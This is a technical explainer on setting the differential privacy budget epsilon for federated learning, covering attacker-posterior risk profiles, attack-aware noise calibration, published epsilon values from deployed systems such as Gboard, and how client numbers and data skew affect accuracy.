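The attacker's prior depends on the data distribution. If every training record comes from a patient with a certain disease, a natural prior for membership is the fraction of the local population that is in the training set. For a diagnosis, a natural prior is the fraction of the clients' patients who have it. A practitioner who cannot look at the data has to guess both fractions, and some attackers will know more than these population figures.

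Underestimating the attacker's prior can make ε too large to keep the posterior within the tolerated limit. If the practitioner assumes a prior of 0.1% and tolerates a posterior of 10%, the formula gives ε = 4.7. With that ε, an attacker whose prior was really 5% could reach a posterior of 85%. De Fondeville advises against restricting the range of priors, because what outsiders know about people changes over time.

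A fixed cap on the posterior can't cover every prior either. With a cap of 10%, the permitted ε shrinks to zero as the prior approaches 10%, and an attacker with a higher prior exceeds the cap before seeing anything. The tolerated posterior therefore has to rise with the prior, and a rule that sets it for each prior is called a risk profile.

Choosing ε by working backwards from the highest posterior belief an attacker may reach goes back to *How Much Is Enough?* (Lee and Clifton, 2011). In its example, a school publishes noisy averages for three of four students, leaving out the one on academic probation. The attacker is a member of staff who knows the school year and absences of all four students but not who was left out, so each student has a prior probability of 1/4 of being the one on probation. The school wants to keep the posterior below 1/3. At ε = 2, the same noisy answer raised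 the attacker's belief in the correct student to 62% if it was the average number of absences, but only to 34% if it was the average school year. One student had been absent far more often than the others, which made the possible averages for absences easier to tell apart.

Lee and Clifton therefore adjust ε to the data. As Kazan and Reiter restate the rule for n people,

ε = (ΔT/Δv) · ln[ (n − 1)r / (1 − r) ],

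where ΔT is the most that dropping one person can move the published figure, and Δv is the largest gap between the figures for any two datasets the attacker considers possible. The logarithm is the same as in the prior-to-posterior formula with p = 1/n, and comes to 0.41 for the four students. The factor in front of it moved the answer to anywhere between 0.34 and 1.62 in Lee and Clifton's examples. Calculating that factor requires the values of everyone who might be in the data, which a federated practitioner doesn't have.

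Kazan and Reiter's method needs no data. The practitioner sets the highest tolerable posterior for every prior, converts each pair into an ε, and uses the smallest. One of their profiles allows a posterior of 10% or three times the prior, whichever is higher. This profile is strictest at a prior of 3.3%, where the two limits meet, which gives ε = 1.17. For priors of one third or more, the profile sets no limit because three times the prior is at least 100%. The chosen ε still limits the posterior, to at most 62% for an attacker with a prior of one third.

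The table applies their formulas to several profiles, all with add-or-remove adjacency.

| Highest tolerated posterior | What the target covers | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, or 1.5 times the prior if higher | Membership | 0.51 |
| 25%, or 3 times the prior if higher | Membership | 1.30 |
| 25%, or 6 times the prior if higher | Membership | 2.04 |
| 25%, or 3 times the prior if higher | Membership and sensitive values | 0.65 |
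| 3 times the prior, however small | Membership and sensitive values | 0.55 |
| The prior plus 10 percentage points | Membership and sensitive values | 0.20 |

An attacker's uncertainty about who took part can justify a larger ε. In another of Kazan and Reiter's examples, a survey asks a random sample of a region's residents whether they have cancer. The agency allows an attacker's posterior probability that a given resident was surveyed and has cancer to reach 2.5%, or three times the prior if that is higher. The largest ε that meets this target is 1.09 if the survey covers 5% of the region, 1.63 if it covers 0.5%, and 3.94 if it covers 0.05%. This justification may not extend to a federation that trains on a small fraction of all phones, because the server usually knows which phones took part, and participants may tell others.

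The risk profile is still a judgement, and an organisation may revise it after seeing how much accuracy it would lose. Kazan and Reiter describe a county that wants to publish its number of infant deaths with noise. It accepts at most a 10% chance that the noise puts the death rate on the wrong side of a national target. If the true rate were only 0.25 deaths per 1,000 births from the target, the county would need the most permissive profile they tried, a posterior of 50% or five times the prior, which gives ε = 2.2. They tested hypothetical gaps instead of the true count, so the comparison leaked nothing. The accuracy of a federated model is harder to predict than the error in a noisy count.

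### How much does taking part add to the risk?

Kazan and Reiter compare what an attacker believes before and after the release. A person deciding whether to join a study may care more about how a release that includes their data compares with one that does not. Pathiraja and Reiter base their risk profiles on this second comparison in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (July 2026). They take the attacker's odds that a person has the sensitive value if the person took part, and divide them by what the odds would be if the person had not.

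This odds ratio can be large even before any release. For example, about half of the 1,095 participants in a genetic study of Crohn's disease had the disease, compared with about 0.125% of the population. Knowing only that someone took part therefore raises the odds that they have the disease about 800-fold. Under add-or-remove adjacency and the same independence assumption, a release can multiply the ratio by at most e^(2ε), so a practitioner who tolerates an increase by a factor of B can use ε = ½ ln B.

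The tolerated factor B may vary with the ratio before the release. In Pathiraja and Reiter's example profile, B is 10 for ratios up to 0.2 and falls steadily to 2 at a ratio of 1, where taking part gives no information about the secret. It then rises to 5 at a ratio of 2.5 and stays there for higher ratios. For an attacker who knows the prevalence of Crohn's disease, B is 5 and ε can be 0.80. To cover every attacker, the practitioner must use the smallest B, which is 2, so ε is about 0.35.

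The reason given for tolerating a larger factor at high ratios is that such attackers already hold strong beliefs. That argument fits the Crohn's study poorly, because even at a ratio of 800 the attacker's probability that a participant has the disease is only 50%. A fivefold increase in the odds would raise it to 83%, while a doubling would raise it to 67%. The stricter value of 0.35 therefore seems better here, even for an agency that worries only about attackers who know the prevalence.

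### Why Gaussian noise needs a different calculation

The formulas so far assume δ = 0, which training with Gaussian noise can't achieve, and Pathiraja and Reiter leave other forms of differential privacy to future work. The difficulty comes from attackers who say "member" only after an extremely unusual output. They hardly ever say it, but are almost certain when they do. De Fondeville shows that, with Gaussian noise, the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate grows without limit as the false-alarm rate shrinks. No finite factor like e^ε therefore limits the attacker's gain, although the attacker never becomes completely certain.

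The practitioner therefore has to decide on the smallest false-alarm rate α worth defending against. De Fondeville suggests 1%, or 0.1% for a more cautious analysis. If an attack with false-alarm rate α detects a share d of members, Bayes' rule gives

posterior = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·α).

The posterior stays at or below r only if the detection rate d is at most α · r(1 − p)/(p(1 − r)), where the fraction is the same as in the formula for pure differential privacy. For a prior of 1% and a tolerated posterior of 10%, the fraction is 11, so an attack with a 1% false alarm rate may detect at most 11% of members.

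How large d can be depends on the algorithm's trade-off curve, which gives the lowest miss rate any attack can reach at each false-alarm rate. For a single release with Gaussian noise, the curve has an exact formula. The best attack reduces the output to one number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Its mean is 0 if the target is absent and, in the worst case, μ if the target is present. Under add-or-remove adjacency, μ is one divided by the noise multiplier. The highest detection rate is

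d = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If members and non-members are equally likely, the most accurate attack puts its threshold halfway between the two means and is right with probability Φ(μ/2).

For a release with ε = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Kulynych and colleagues' formulas for Gaussian noise give a μ of about 1.31, which corresponds to a noise multiplier of 0.76. The table compares the resulting limits with the generic ones, which hold for every algorithm with that ε and δ.

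| Limit on the attacker at ε = 6, δ = 10⁻⁵ | Any algorithm | One Gaussian release |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at even odds | 99.75% | 74% |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 99.75% | 15% |
| Detection rate at 0.1% false alarms | 40% | 3.8% |

The generic limits are much weaker because they must hold for every algorithm that satisfies a single pair of ε and δ, including algorithms that leak far more than the Gaussian release does. The Gaussian release also satisfies many other pairs. One is ε = 0 with δ = 0.49, which would be a poor guarantee on its own but limits the attacker's advantage to 49%, and therefore the accuracy to 74%. The trade-off curve combines all these pairs.

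A practitioner who relies on the generic bound has to add more noise. To cap attack accuracy at 74%, the bound requires an ε of about 1.07, which at δ = 10⁻⁵ means a noise multiplier of 3.5 instead of 0.76.

For a target with a prior of 1% and a tolerated posterior of 10%, the formula for pure differential privacy gives ε = 2.4. A single Gaussian release with δ = 10⁻⁵ meets the target at ε = 4.9 if the practitioner ignores attacks with a false-alarm rate below 1%, and at ε = 3.4 if the cut-off is 0.1%. Because the cut-off has a large effect on ε, the practitioner should report both.

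### Setting the noise directly from attack risk

Kulynych and colleagues propose to skip ε altogether, an approach they call attack-aware noise calibration. The practitioner chooses a false-alarm rate and the highest detection rate to tolerate there. A computer then searches for the smallest noise multiplier whose trade-off curve meets that limit. For one Gaussian release the answer is a formula:

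noise multiplier = 1 / (Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)),

where β is the lowest acceptable miss rate. Limiting detection to 10% at 1% false alarms, for example, takes a noise multiplier of 0.96. The practitioner can still run an accountant afterwards and report the ε that this noise provides.

To see what this gains in training, Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify sentences as positive or negative on SST-2, which has about 67,000 training examples. They also trained an image classifier on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. They used DP-SGD at five noise levels for both, with ε ranging from 1.45 to 3.95 for the language model and from 1.63 to 5 for the image classifier at δ = 10⁻⁵. For each model, they calculated the highest possible detection rate at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, once from ε and δ and once from the trade-off curve.

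Calibrating with the curve gave higher accuracy at the same guaranteed detection rate, on both tasks and at all three false-alarm rates. The largest reported gain was 18.3 percentage points, for GPT-2. In simulations, this calibration cut the required noise by up to half. The accuracy figures come from a single training run per setting, but the risk limits don't vary between runs because they are calculated, not measured.

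The curve shows that a noise level previously thought too risky already meets the target. This does not improve training itself, since a model trained with a given amount of noise has the same accuracy and leaks the same information however the practitioner describes the risk. Practitioners can use less noise if their rule limits the success of attacks, but not if it limits ε itself, for example to at most 2.

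Kulynych and colleagues warn against calibrating noise to the attacker's advantage alone, even though this allows the largest cut in noise, up to 3.5-fold in their simulations. Suppose the practitioner limits the advantage to 0.5, or 75% accuracy at even odds. Converting this limit to ε, with a tiny δ, gives ε = ln 3, so an attack with a 10% false-alarm rate can detect at most 30% of members. A limit on advantage alone would also permit an algorithm under which an attack with the same false-alarm rate detects 60%. Gaussian noise calibrated to an advantage of 0.5 allows 53%. The practitioner then meets the stated target but has weakened the protection against attackers who want to accuse a few people with confidence. Limiting detection at a low false-alarm rate avoids this.

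They do not specify which error rates to choose. Scientists often accept a 5% false-alarm rate in significance tests, but nobody has established that this rate satisfies data-protection law. De Fondeville recommends settling the order of magnitude first and then refining it with concrete attack scenarios. The choice should depend on how sensitive the data is and who will receive the results. A model that only the participating hospitals will use may justify a looser target than one that anyone can download.

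A security target can also cover risks other than membership inference. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) extends the method to the three risks in its title, which data-protection guidelines often mention. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) applies attack-aware calibration to artificial datasets generated from private ones.

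### Targets for many rounds of training

The 74% limit is for a single release, but a federation releases a new model every round. The method still works because the trade-off curves of the rounds combine into one curve for the whole run, even when each round depends on the results of earlier ones. *Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* (2026) uses this rule to derive a guarantee for individual records over a whole federated run. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) uses trade-off curves for training without a central server.

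If every client takes part in every round, as hospitals often do, the combined curve is the same as for a single Gaussian release with μ multiplied by the square root of the number of rounds. To keep attack accuracy below 74% over 100 rounds of client-level training, the noise multiplier must therefore be ten times the single-release value of 0.76, or about 7.6. The whole run then has the same ε as the single release, 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

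When the server samples clients at random, no such simple formula exists. A common approximation treats the whole run as a single Gaussian release, but Kulynych and colleagues caution that this overstates privacy, so a practitioner who calibrates to it can miss the target. Their method tracks the full distribution of the privacy loss over all steps. For 10,000 steps of DP-SGD on an ordinary computer, it evaluates one noise level in about half a second and finds the level that meets the target in about a minute. Like other accountants for DP-SGD, it assumes truly random sampling and does not cover a server that receives the raw updates.

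A security target holds only for the chosen unit of privacy, so a target set for single records protects a patient with ten records less well than a patient with one. The assumption that clients' data are independent also needs checking for each federation, because clients in the same household, region or hospital network often have related data.

The saving in noise does not depend on the clients' data, so it should also hold in federated learning. The gain in accuracy is less certain because Kulynych and colleagues trained on pooled data with example-level privacy, and nobody appears to have repeated their comparison with client-level noise or with clients that hold different classes. Experiments that attack federated models don't resolve this either. The genomic models that Bertoli attacked had noise set to round values of ε, 200 and 10, so the results cannot show whether noise calibrated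 to a stated attack risk would have kept the attacker's success within that limit.

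## Which values of epsilon do guidelines and deployed systems use?

Few organisations derive ε from a security target. Many follow a rule of thumb or copy someone else's value, and others adjust ε until their results are accurate enough. Published values are hard to compare because ε may cover one typed word, one day of a person's activity or everything that person contributes.

### Rules of thumb

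The draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) describes an ε of at most 1 as a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most cases. Many deployments use an ε between 1 and 20. Experiments have shown that values near the top of that range don't always protect people meaningfully, though they may in some situations, so the draft lists the choice of ε as an open question.

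Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) published the final version of NIST Special Publication 800-226 in March 2025. *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a guide by the company Captain Compliance, says that the final version still treats the choice of ε as an open research question and warns that an ε above 10 may not give meaningful protection, especially to people with unusual data. Gary Howarth, a co-author, said in NIST's announcement that there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness", and that organisations have to settle the question each time they apply differential privacy.

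Ponomareva and colleagues' 2023 guide to private machine learning calls a model's privacy guarantee strong for ε up to 1, reasonable for ε up to 10, and weak for any larger finite ε. At ε = 10, the general bound on membership attacks gives almost no protection, so calling that value reasonable depends on real attacks performing poorly.

### What organisations have chosen, and why

For *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (2025), Khavkin and Toch searched Google Scholar, the ACM Digital Library and company blogs for published privacy settings. They found 307 documents and kept 140: 42 on deployments by companies, governments or non-profits, 81 academic studies for comparison, and 17 with general background. The median ε was 2.7 for companies, 5.8 for governments and non-profits, and 0.1 for academic studies. Over the last five years, companies mostly used values between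 0.5 and 10. The highest government value was 35.62, which the US Census Bureau used for statistics on business establishments.

These medians are a poor guide to a typical budget because they mix different periods. Khavkin and Toch converted budgets for repeated data collection into an ε per day, but left one-time releases as they were. A company at the median may therefore use an ε of 2.7 on the same person every day, while a census uses its budget once. The ε of LinkedIn's system for audience statistics also depends heavily on the period. It is 0.15 for a single query, but 34.9 for all the queries one analyst may make in a month, or about 1.2 per day.

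The medians also combine deployments with different trust models. The 12 deployments with local differential privacy had significantly higher budgets than the 38 with central differential privacy. Google's system for discovering new words that people type on their phones has a budget of ε = 10 for the noisy votes that leave each phone and ε = 0.315 for the noisy totals.

Most of the deployments publish counts and averages, so we can learn little from them about how much noise a model can tolerate. The only federated models Khavkin and Toch describe are Google's, which predict words on its keyboard and select text on Android phones. Khavkin and Toch list no ε for the text-selection model.

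They also recorded how each organisation or research team justified its choice.

| Reason given for ε | Companies (32) | Governments and non-profits (10) | Academic studies (81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 48 |
| A bare assertion, such as "seems reasonable" | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Common practice | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Tuning the balance of privacy and accuracy | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| A requirement fixed in advance | 5 | 4 | 5 |
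| Policy, regulation or ethics | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The requirements fixed in advance were often limits on error. Recurve, an energy-data company, chose its ε to keep the error in its statistics to 1%, and Google's environmental statistics needed an average error of no more than about 3% to be useful. Justifying ε by common practice can be circular. Apple defended its values as consistent with those proposed by researchers, although most academic studies gave no reason for theirs. Israel's Ministry of Health aimed for a total ε below 10 when it released data on births, because earlier releases by others had stayed in that range.

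Microsoft's internal policy is the clearest example of a fixed limit, allowing a total ε of 4 for any user over six months. The company's researchers tested an algorithm for suggesting email replies with ε from 0.5 to 4, and used 3 as their representative setting. The product shipped with an ε of 4, the most the policy allowed, and a δ of 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻¹⁰. The limit seems to have become the default as well as the maximum.

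Google tested the algorithm for Google Trends, which shows popular searches, at ε = 6 but deployed it at ε = 2 because real searches can reveal medical conditions. This budget covers a single search query, however, so someone who searches for many different things uses a budget of 2 for each one.

Legal duties are also among the reasons given, but a duty to protect people doesn't by itself determine ε. The Census Bureau justified its protection of graduate employment statistics by quoting a statute that requires "appropriate statistical disclosure limitation techniques". The quoted passage doesn't mention ε, so the Bureau still had to choose a value.

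### Gboard: from 8.9 to 0.994

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is the best documented precedent for federated learning. Its models predict the next word from what people type. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes how its privacy budgets fell over successive versions. The unit of privacy is the user, and the server adds the noise.

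In 2020 Google trained the Spanish model for Spain with clipping and noise, but the privacy guarantee met only the weakest of the three tiers. In 2022 it switched to training with DP-FTRL and reached ε = 8.9 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. This was the first formal guarantee announced for a production neural network trained directly on users' data. Later models had stronger guarantees, as the table shows. The values for US English and German come from Khavkin and Toch.

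| Next-word model | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|
| Spanish, Spain, first guarantee (2022) | 8.9 |
| Spanish, Spain, after improvements to training | 5.37 |
| Spanish, Spain, with a better way of correlating the noise | 3.42 |
| German, Germany | 6.83 |
| English, United States | 4.80 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 0.994 |
| Spanish, Latin America | 0.994 |

By February 2024 Google had launched more than 30 such models, with budgets from 0.994 to 13.69. In tests with users, the new models performed at least about as well as the ones they replaced.

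To reach these budgets, Google's engineers first trained the model on public web text, then ran simulations on other public data to find how much noise, relative to the useful signal, they could add before accuracy fell. They held this ratio fixed and increased the number of phones in each round until they met a privacy target or reached the limit of the system or the population. Doubling the number of phones lets the server double the noise multiplier without making the averaged update any noisier, so ε falls with no loss of accuracy. The engineers also limited how often each phone could take part.

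Training the Brazilian model with a budget below 1 took more than 12,000 phones in each of 2,000 rounds, compared with the usual 6,500 or so. No phone could take part more than twice in the 14 days of training, so the 24 million or more contributions had to come from at least 12 million different phones. Spain has fewer users, and its best model only reached an ε of 3.42. A group of hospitals could use the same procedure but, with so few clients, couldn't expect the same ε as Brazil.

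Xu and Zhang's account suggests that Gboard's ε covers a whole training run, since the calculation limits each phone to two contributions in that run. Khavkin and Toch instead give the unit of privacy as one device per 24 hours, which would mean that the budget renews every day and the guarantee is much weaker. Wikipedia's statistics on page visits do have a daily budget, with an ε of 0.998 per user per day, almost the same value as the Brazilian Gboard model's. But Gboard's ε covers the training of only one model, and a phone that helps to train the next version uses up more of its privacy budget.

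### Can a practitioner cite another system's epsilon?

Tertulino and Alencar (2026), in *A robust framework for secure cardiovascular risk prediction*, simulated five hospitals that jointly train a model to identify patients at high risk of heart disease. Each hospital runs DP-SGD on its own records and sends only noisy updates. The total ε is about 13.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They call the range from 10 to 15 a widely accepted compromise for federated learning, citing Apple's keyboard, with an ε of about 8, and the 2020 US Census, with about 17.14.

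Those two numbers bracket 13.4 neatly, but they measure different things.

| System | ε | What the guarantee protects | Period covered | Whom people must trust with raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, new typed words (2017) | 8 | One typing event | Up to two events a day | Nobody |
| US Census (2020) | 17.14 | One person | One set of statistics | The Census Bureau |
| Microsoft, suggested replies | 4 | One user | Six months | Microsoft |
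| Gboard, Brazil | 0.994 | One user | One training run | Nobody, but the server sees updates |
| Simulated hospitals | 13.4 | One patient record | One training run | The patient's own hospital |

Apple's value applies to each typing event. With two events a day, simple addition gives 16 per day and 480 over a month. The hospitals' 13.4 covers all 100 rounds of training, so it is a much stronger guarantee in this respect. Near and Darais warn that a daily limit protects what someone does on one day but not what they do every day, and much of what people type is habitual. The Census figure covers a whole release, but the Bureau holds everyone's raw answers and adds noise only to the published statistics. A hospital consortium that asks patients to trust only their own hospital offers more protection against the organiser. These precedents therefore don't show whether 13.4 is acceptable or too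 high.

The choice of δ can also make two budgets look more or less alike than they are. Google describes its noise with a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, which has a single parameter, ρ. Khavkin and Toch give the standard conversion as

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

Near and Darais show that the same algorithm, with ρ = 0.1, has ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² and ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰. The first Gboard model had ρ = 0.81, which gives an ε of about 6.9 at the hospitals' δ of 10⁻⁵. Comparing Gboard's ε of 8.9 directly with the hospitals' 13.4 would therefore understate the gap between them. Near and Darais recommend converting both guarantees to the same δ before comparing them, and publishing the original parameters so that others can do the conversion.

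Tertulino and Alencar's figure also needs correcting for the size of each hospital. Their privacy accounting uses 6,000 records for every hospital, but the simulated geriatric centre has 1,270 and the largest clinic has 13,130. All the hospitals use the same noise multiplier and batches of 32, so the smaller ones have higher sampling rates. A rough calculation with the study's settings gives an ε of about 30 for the geriatric centre and about 7 for the largest clinic. The study reports a single ε, which does not show that the oldest patients, in the smallest hospital, get the weakest guarantee.

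The accuracy results are a better reason for the choice than the precedents. The model's F1 score, which combines how many high-risk patients it finds with how often its warnings are right, was 0.84 without noise, 0.78 at ε = 13.4 and 0.65 at 6.6. An organisation could reasonably decide that 0.65 is too low for medical use. But the records were synthetic, and patients were labelled high risk by a fixed rule based on factors such as blood pressure, so real records might give a different trade-off. Tertulino and Alencar say that an ε below 1 typically reduces such a model to random guessing, but the lowest value they tested was 6.6. They also did not measure how well attacks would work at 13.4, although the records include yes/no facts, such as whether a patient smokes or has diabetes, which a large ε protects least.

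### Does the exact value matter?

Cyffers argues that people worry too much about the exact value of ε and too little about what it covers. The scope of a guarantee can change ε by an order of magnitude, and differences of that size are the ones that matter. In one of the paper's examples, Apple advertised an ε of 1 for its first deployment but allowed 16 per day, so within a few days the total was too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

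Focusing too much on small values of ε can even make privacy worse. Cyffers compares ε to unemployment statistics, which governments have sometimes improved by changing who counts as unemployed. In the same way, an organisation can lower its ε by trusting the server or by protecting only part of each record. Under label differential privacy, for example, a hospital would protect a patient's diagnosis but treat the patient's age, blood pressure and other measurements as public. The resulting ε can be very small, but if the model predicts the diagnosis well from the measurements, the unprotected measurements reveal it.

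Cyffers makes a similar objection to models that start from public data, because ε does not measure the exposure of private information that the public data already contains. In some image experiments, the supposedly public and private datasets overlap. The objection seems weaker for Gboard's models, which also start from public text, because private messages probably overlap less with web pages than one collection of photographs does with another. A practitioner who uses a public model should still disclose that when reporting ε.

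When an honestly calculated ε is large, Cyffers recommends checking whether a tighter accountant would lower it, then looking for an algorithm that achieves the same accuracy with a smaller ε. For example, changing only the algorithm lowered ε for Gboard's Spanish model from 5.37 to 3.42, without using more phones per round. If every algorithm gives a large ε, either private learning has not yet succeeded at the task, or the task requires the model to learn the information it's supposed to keep private. Cyffers says an organisation can still add noise while it waits for better methods, but it shouldn't claim a full privacy guarantee.

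The argument about scope is convincing, but when two guarantees have the same unit, period and trust model, the exact value of ε matters. Order of magnitude is too coarse a measure for the values that most practitioners consider. Budgets of 2 and 6 are both between 1 and 10, but for a single release with Gaussian noise and δ = 10⁻⁵, an attack with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can detect about eight times as many members at ε = 6 as at ε = 2.

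### A registry and a privacy label

In 2019 Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed a public "Epsilon Registry" where organisations would record their privacy budgets and other settings. Until recently, practitioners had to rely on informal collections such as Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. Its main list includes only projects for which the organisation has published the privacy parameters and unit of privacy. Altman, Ayalde and colleagues say in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) that engineers already use such limited lists as benchmarks when designing new systems. They argue that a moderated database in a common format would give engineers better information and help lawyers judge new proposals. It might also encourage organisations to offer stronger protection once others can compare them.

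OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025) announced a working version of the registry. OpenDP is an open-source project led from Harvard, and its registry had more than 30 entries by December 2025. Each entry describes one deployment, in a format based largely on *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* by Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), who also tried out a prototype with practitioners. Howarth, Altman and colleagues (2025) proposed that NIST host the registry. As of March 2026, they were revising the proposal in response to public comments, according to OpenDP's *References and resources*.

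Comparing budgets across deployments could also push them up. Khavkin and Toch found that both companies and governments had tended to use larger values over the last five years, although they had few deployments from which to estimate a trend. An organisation that wants a large ε can defend it more easily if the registry contains a larger one. The registry would be more useful against this argument if each entry explained why the organisation chose its ε and which attacks it meant to prevent. A quarter of the companies in Khavkin and Toch's survey had given no reason for their choice.

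Khavkin and Toch also suggest a standard label, like a food nutrition label, so that people can see the guarantee without reading a technical paper. A prototype called *Differential Privacy Deployment Facts* shows and briefly explains ε, δ and the unit of privacy. It marks an ε above 20 as "non-ideal", whereas Ponomareva and colleagues' weakest tier begins at 10. Its sample entry has an ε of 2, described as a moderate balance between privacy and accuracy, and the unit is one user's data for one day. If the daily values of ε are simply added, the total for someone who contributes every day passes 20 on the eleventh day.

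The sample label also gives ρ = 3.85 and δ = 10⁻⁷. By the standard conversion, these give an ε of about 19.6, almost ten times the value printed above them. Both figures could be valid bounds for the same system if the ρ bound is very loose, but a reader who knew only ρ would think the system much less private. If the label also listed the privacy accountant's settings, an expert could work out which figure to use.

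## How does the accuracy cost of epsilon vary across client settings?

Google trained its Brazilian keyboard model at ε = 0.994 without making it noticeably worse, while the model Tertulino and Alencar trained across five simulated hospitals lost accuracy at ε = 13.4. Much of the difference comes from how many updates the server averages in each round. Model size and skew in the clients' data also matter.

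### How averaging reduces the noise

Suppose m clients take part in a round, each clips its update to length C, and the noise multiplier is z. Under central differential privacy, the server adds noise with standard deviation zC once to the sum of the updates, so the noise in each coordinate of the average has standard deviation zC/m. Under local differential privacy, each client adds its own noise with standard deviation zC. The noise in the sum then has standard deviation √m · zC, and dividing by m gives zC/√m for the average.

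The average of the clipped updates is never longer than C, but noise is added to every weight in the model. With d weights, the noise vector is about √d times as long as the noise in one coordinate. The table gives both measures for z = 1 and a model with a million weights.

| Clients in the round | Central noise, per coordinate | Local noise, per coordinate | Central noise, total length | Local noise, total length |
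|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1C | 0.32C | 100C | 316C |
| 100 | 0.01C | 0.1C | 10C | 100C |
| 10,000 | 0.0001C | 0.01C | 0.1C | 10C |

To match the noise level of central privacy at the same noise multiplier, local privacy needs the square of the number of clients. For example, it needs 100 clients to match central privacy with 10, and 10,000 to match central privacy with 100.

Training can work even when the noise in a round is several times as large as the update. The noise points in a new direction each round and partly cancels, so over T rounds it adds up to only √T times its size in one round, while updates that keep pointing the same way add up to T times their size. At a fixed ε, this advantage disappears if every client takes part in every round, because the noise multiplier z must then also grow in proportion to √T. Extra rounds still allow more frequent corrections to the model,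 but they no longer improve the signal-to-noise ratio.

When clients are sampled at random, the noise multiplier needed for a given ε is proportional to q√T/ε in Abadi and colleagues' formula, where q is the sampling rate. With N clients in total, the cohort size is m = qN, so the noise in the average is proportional to C√T/(εN). The sampling rate cancels out, so the noise at a given ε depends on the total number of clients, not on the number that take part in each round.

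This stops being true when the cohort is so small that the formula gives a noise multiplier well below 1. McMahan and colleagues calculated ε for a million clients, 1,000 rounds and a noise multiplier of 1. Raising the cohort from 10 to 1,000 increases ε only from 0.69 to 1.28 but cuts the noise in the average a hundredfold.

They also trained models to predict the next word, using a public dataset with 763,430 users. The table shows accuracy after 5,000 rounds, with δ = 10⁻⁹ and a noise multiplier of 1 for the private models.

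| Expected cohort | ε | Next words predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | No noise | 17.62% |
| 5,000 | 4.6 | 17.49% |
| 1,667 | 2.3 | 17.04% |
| 1,250 | 2.0 | 16.33% |

Matching the accuracy of ordinary training took about 60 times as much computation, mainly because the cohort was 50 times as large. With 100 million users, the same noise would give ε = 1.2 at the same accuracy. When there are enough clients, a practitioner can reach a small ε by using more computation instead of giving up accuracy.

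Larger models need more clients. In *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition*, Pelikan, Azam and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 250 million weights. At a noise multiplier of 1, the noise would be about 1.6 times as long as the clipping norm even with a cohort of 10,000 clients. In early trials, the noise overpowered the updates. They then divided the clipping norm among the model's layers, which kept layers with large gradients from dominating the others without changing the total noise. They estimate that the word error rate would rise by 1.3 percentage points at ε = 7.2 with a large population of users, and by 4.6 points at ε = 4.5 with a smaller one. Both figures are extrapolations that assume at least several million users.

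Training can tolerate more noise when each round includes more clients. *Efficient Language Model Architectures for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) describes a production run that trained an English keyboard model for 3,000 rounds, with 6,500 phones in each round and a noise multiplier of 7. Averaged over 6,500 phones, one draw of this noise is about 0.001C in each coordinate, compared with 0.7C if it were averaged over ten hospitals.

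### Which remedies do the application's constraints rule out?

If the noise is too high, a practitioner can enlarge the cohort, shrink the model, train for fewer rounds or let the server add the noise, though most applications rule out at least one of these options.

| Constraint | What it rules out | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Few clients | Large cohorts, and privacy gained by sampling clients | Protecting single records; smaller models |
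| Rare participation | Methods in which clients remember earlier rounds | Large cohorts; better optimisers on the server |
| Small memory on devices | Large models and elaborate local optimisers | Smaller models; plain SGD on the device |
| Untrusted server | Noise added by the server | Secure aggregation with noise shares; otherwise local noise |

Ten hospitals are too few to average out much of the noise, but they can protect individual patients' records instead of whole hospitals. If each hospital clips the gradients of b records to length C, adds noise with standard deviation zC to their sum and divides by b, averaging over m hospitals leaves noise of zC/(b√m). With ten hospitals, batches of 100 and a noise multiplier z of 1, this is about 0.003C, compared with 0.1C for client-level privacy with a trusted server. The comparison is rough because C limits one record's gradient in the first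 case and a hospital's whole update in the second.

This remedy works less well when each client has little data. *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) divided the same 10,000 bank-marketing records among three or ten clients. After ten rounds, ε was 0.36 with three clients and 0.68 with ten, because each of the ten trained on fewer records.

Phones, by contrast, are plentiful, but each may take part only once or twice. Pelikan and colleagues therefore assume that clients keep no training state between rounds. They also run their more elaborate optimiser only on the server, because it would need too much memory on the devices.

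### How skew adds to the cost

Label skew, where clients have different mixes of classes, lowers accuracy even without privacy noise. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* provides a baseline from 30 clients and four datasets. It measures label skew by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if two clients have the same mix of classes and 1 if they have no class in common. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, federated averaging reached 66.1% accuracy at a distance of 0, 63.4% at 0.5, 58.9% at 0.75 and 43.2% at 0.9. On the other three datasets, accuracy fell by 10 to 36 percentage points from the lowest distance to the highest. Quantity skew, where clients have different amounts of data, had little effect in most cases.

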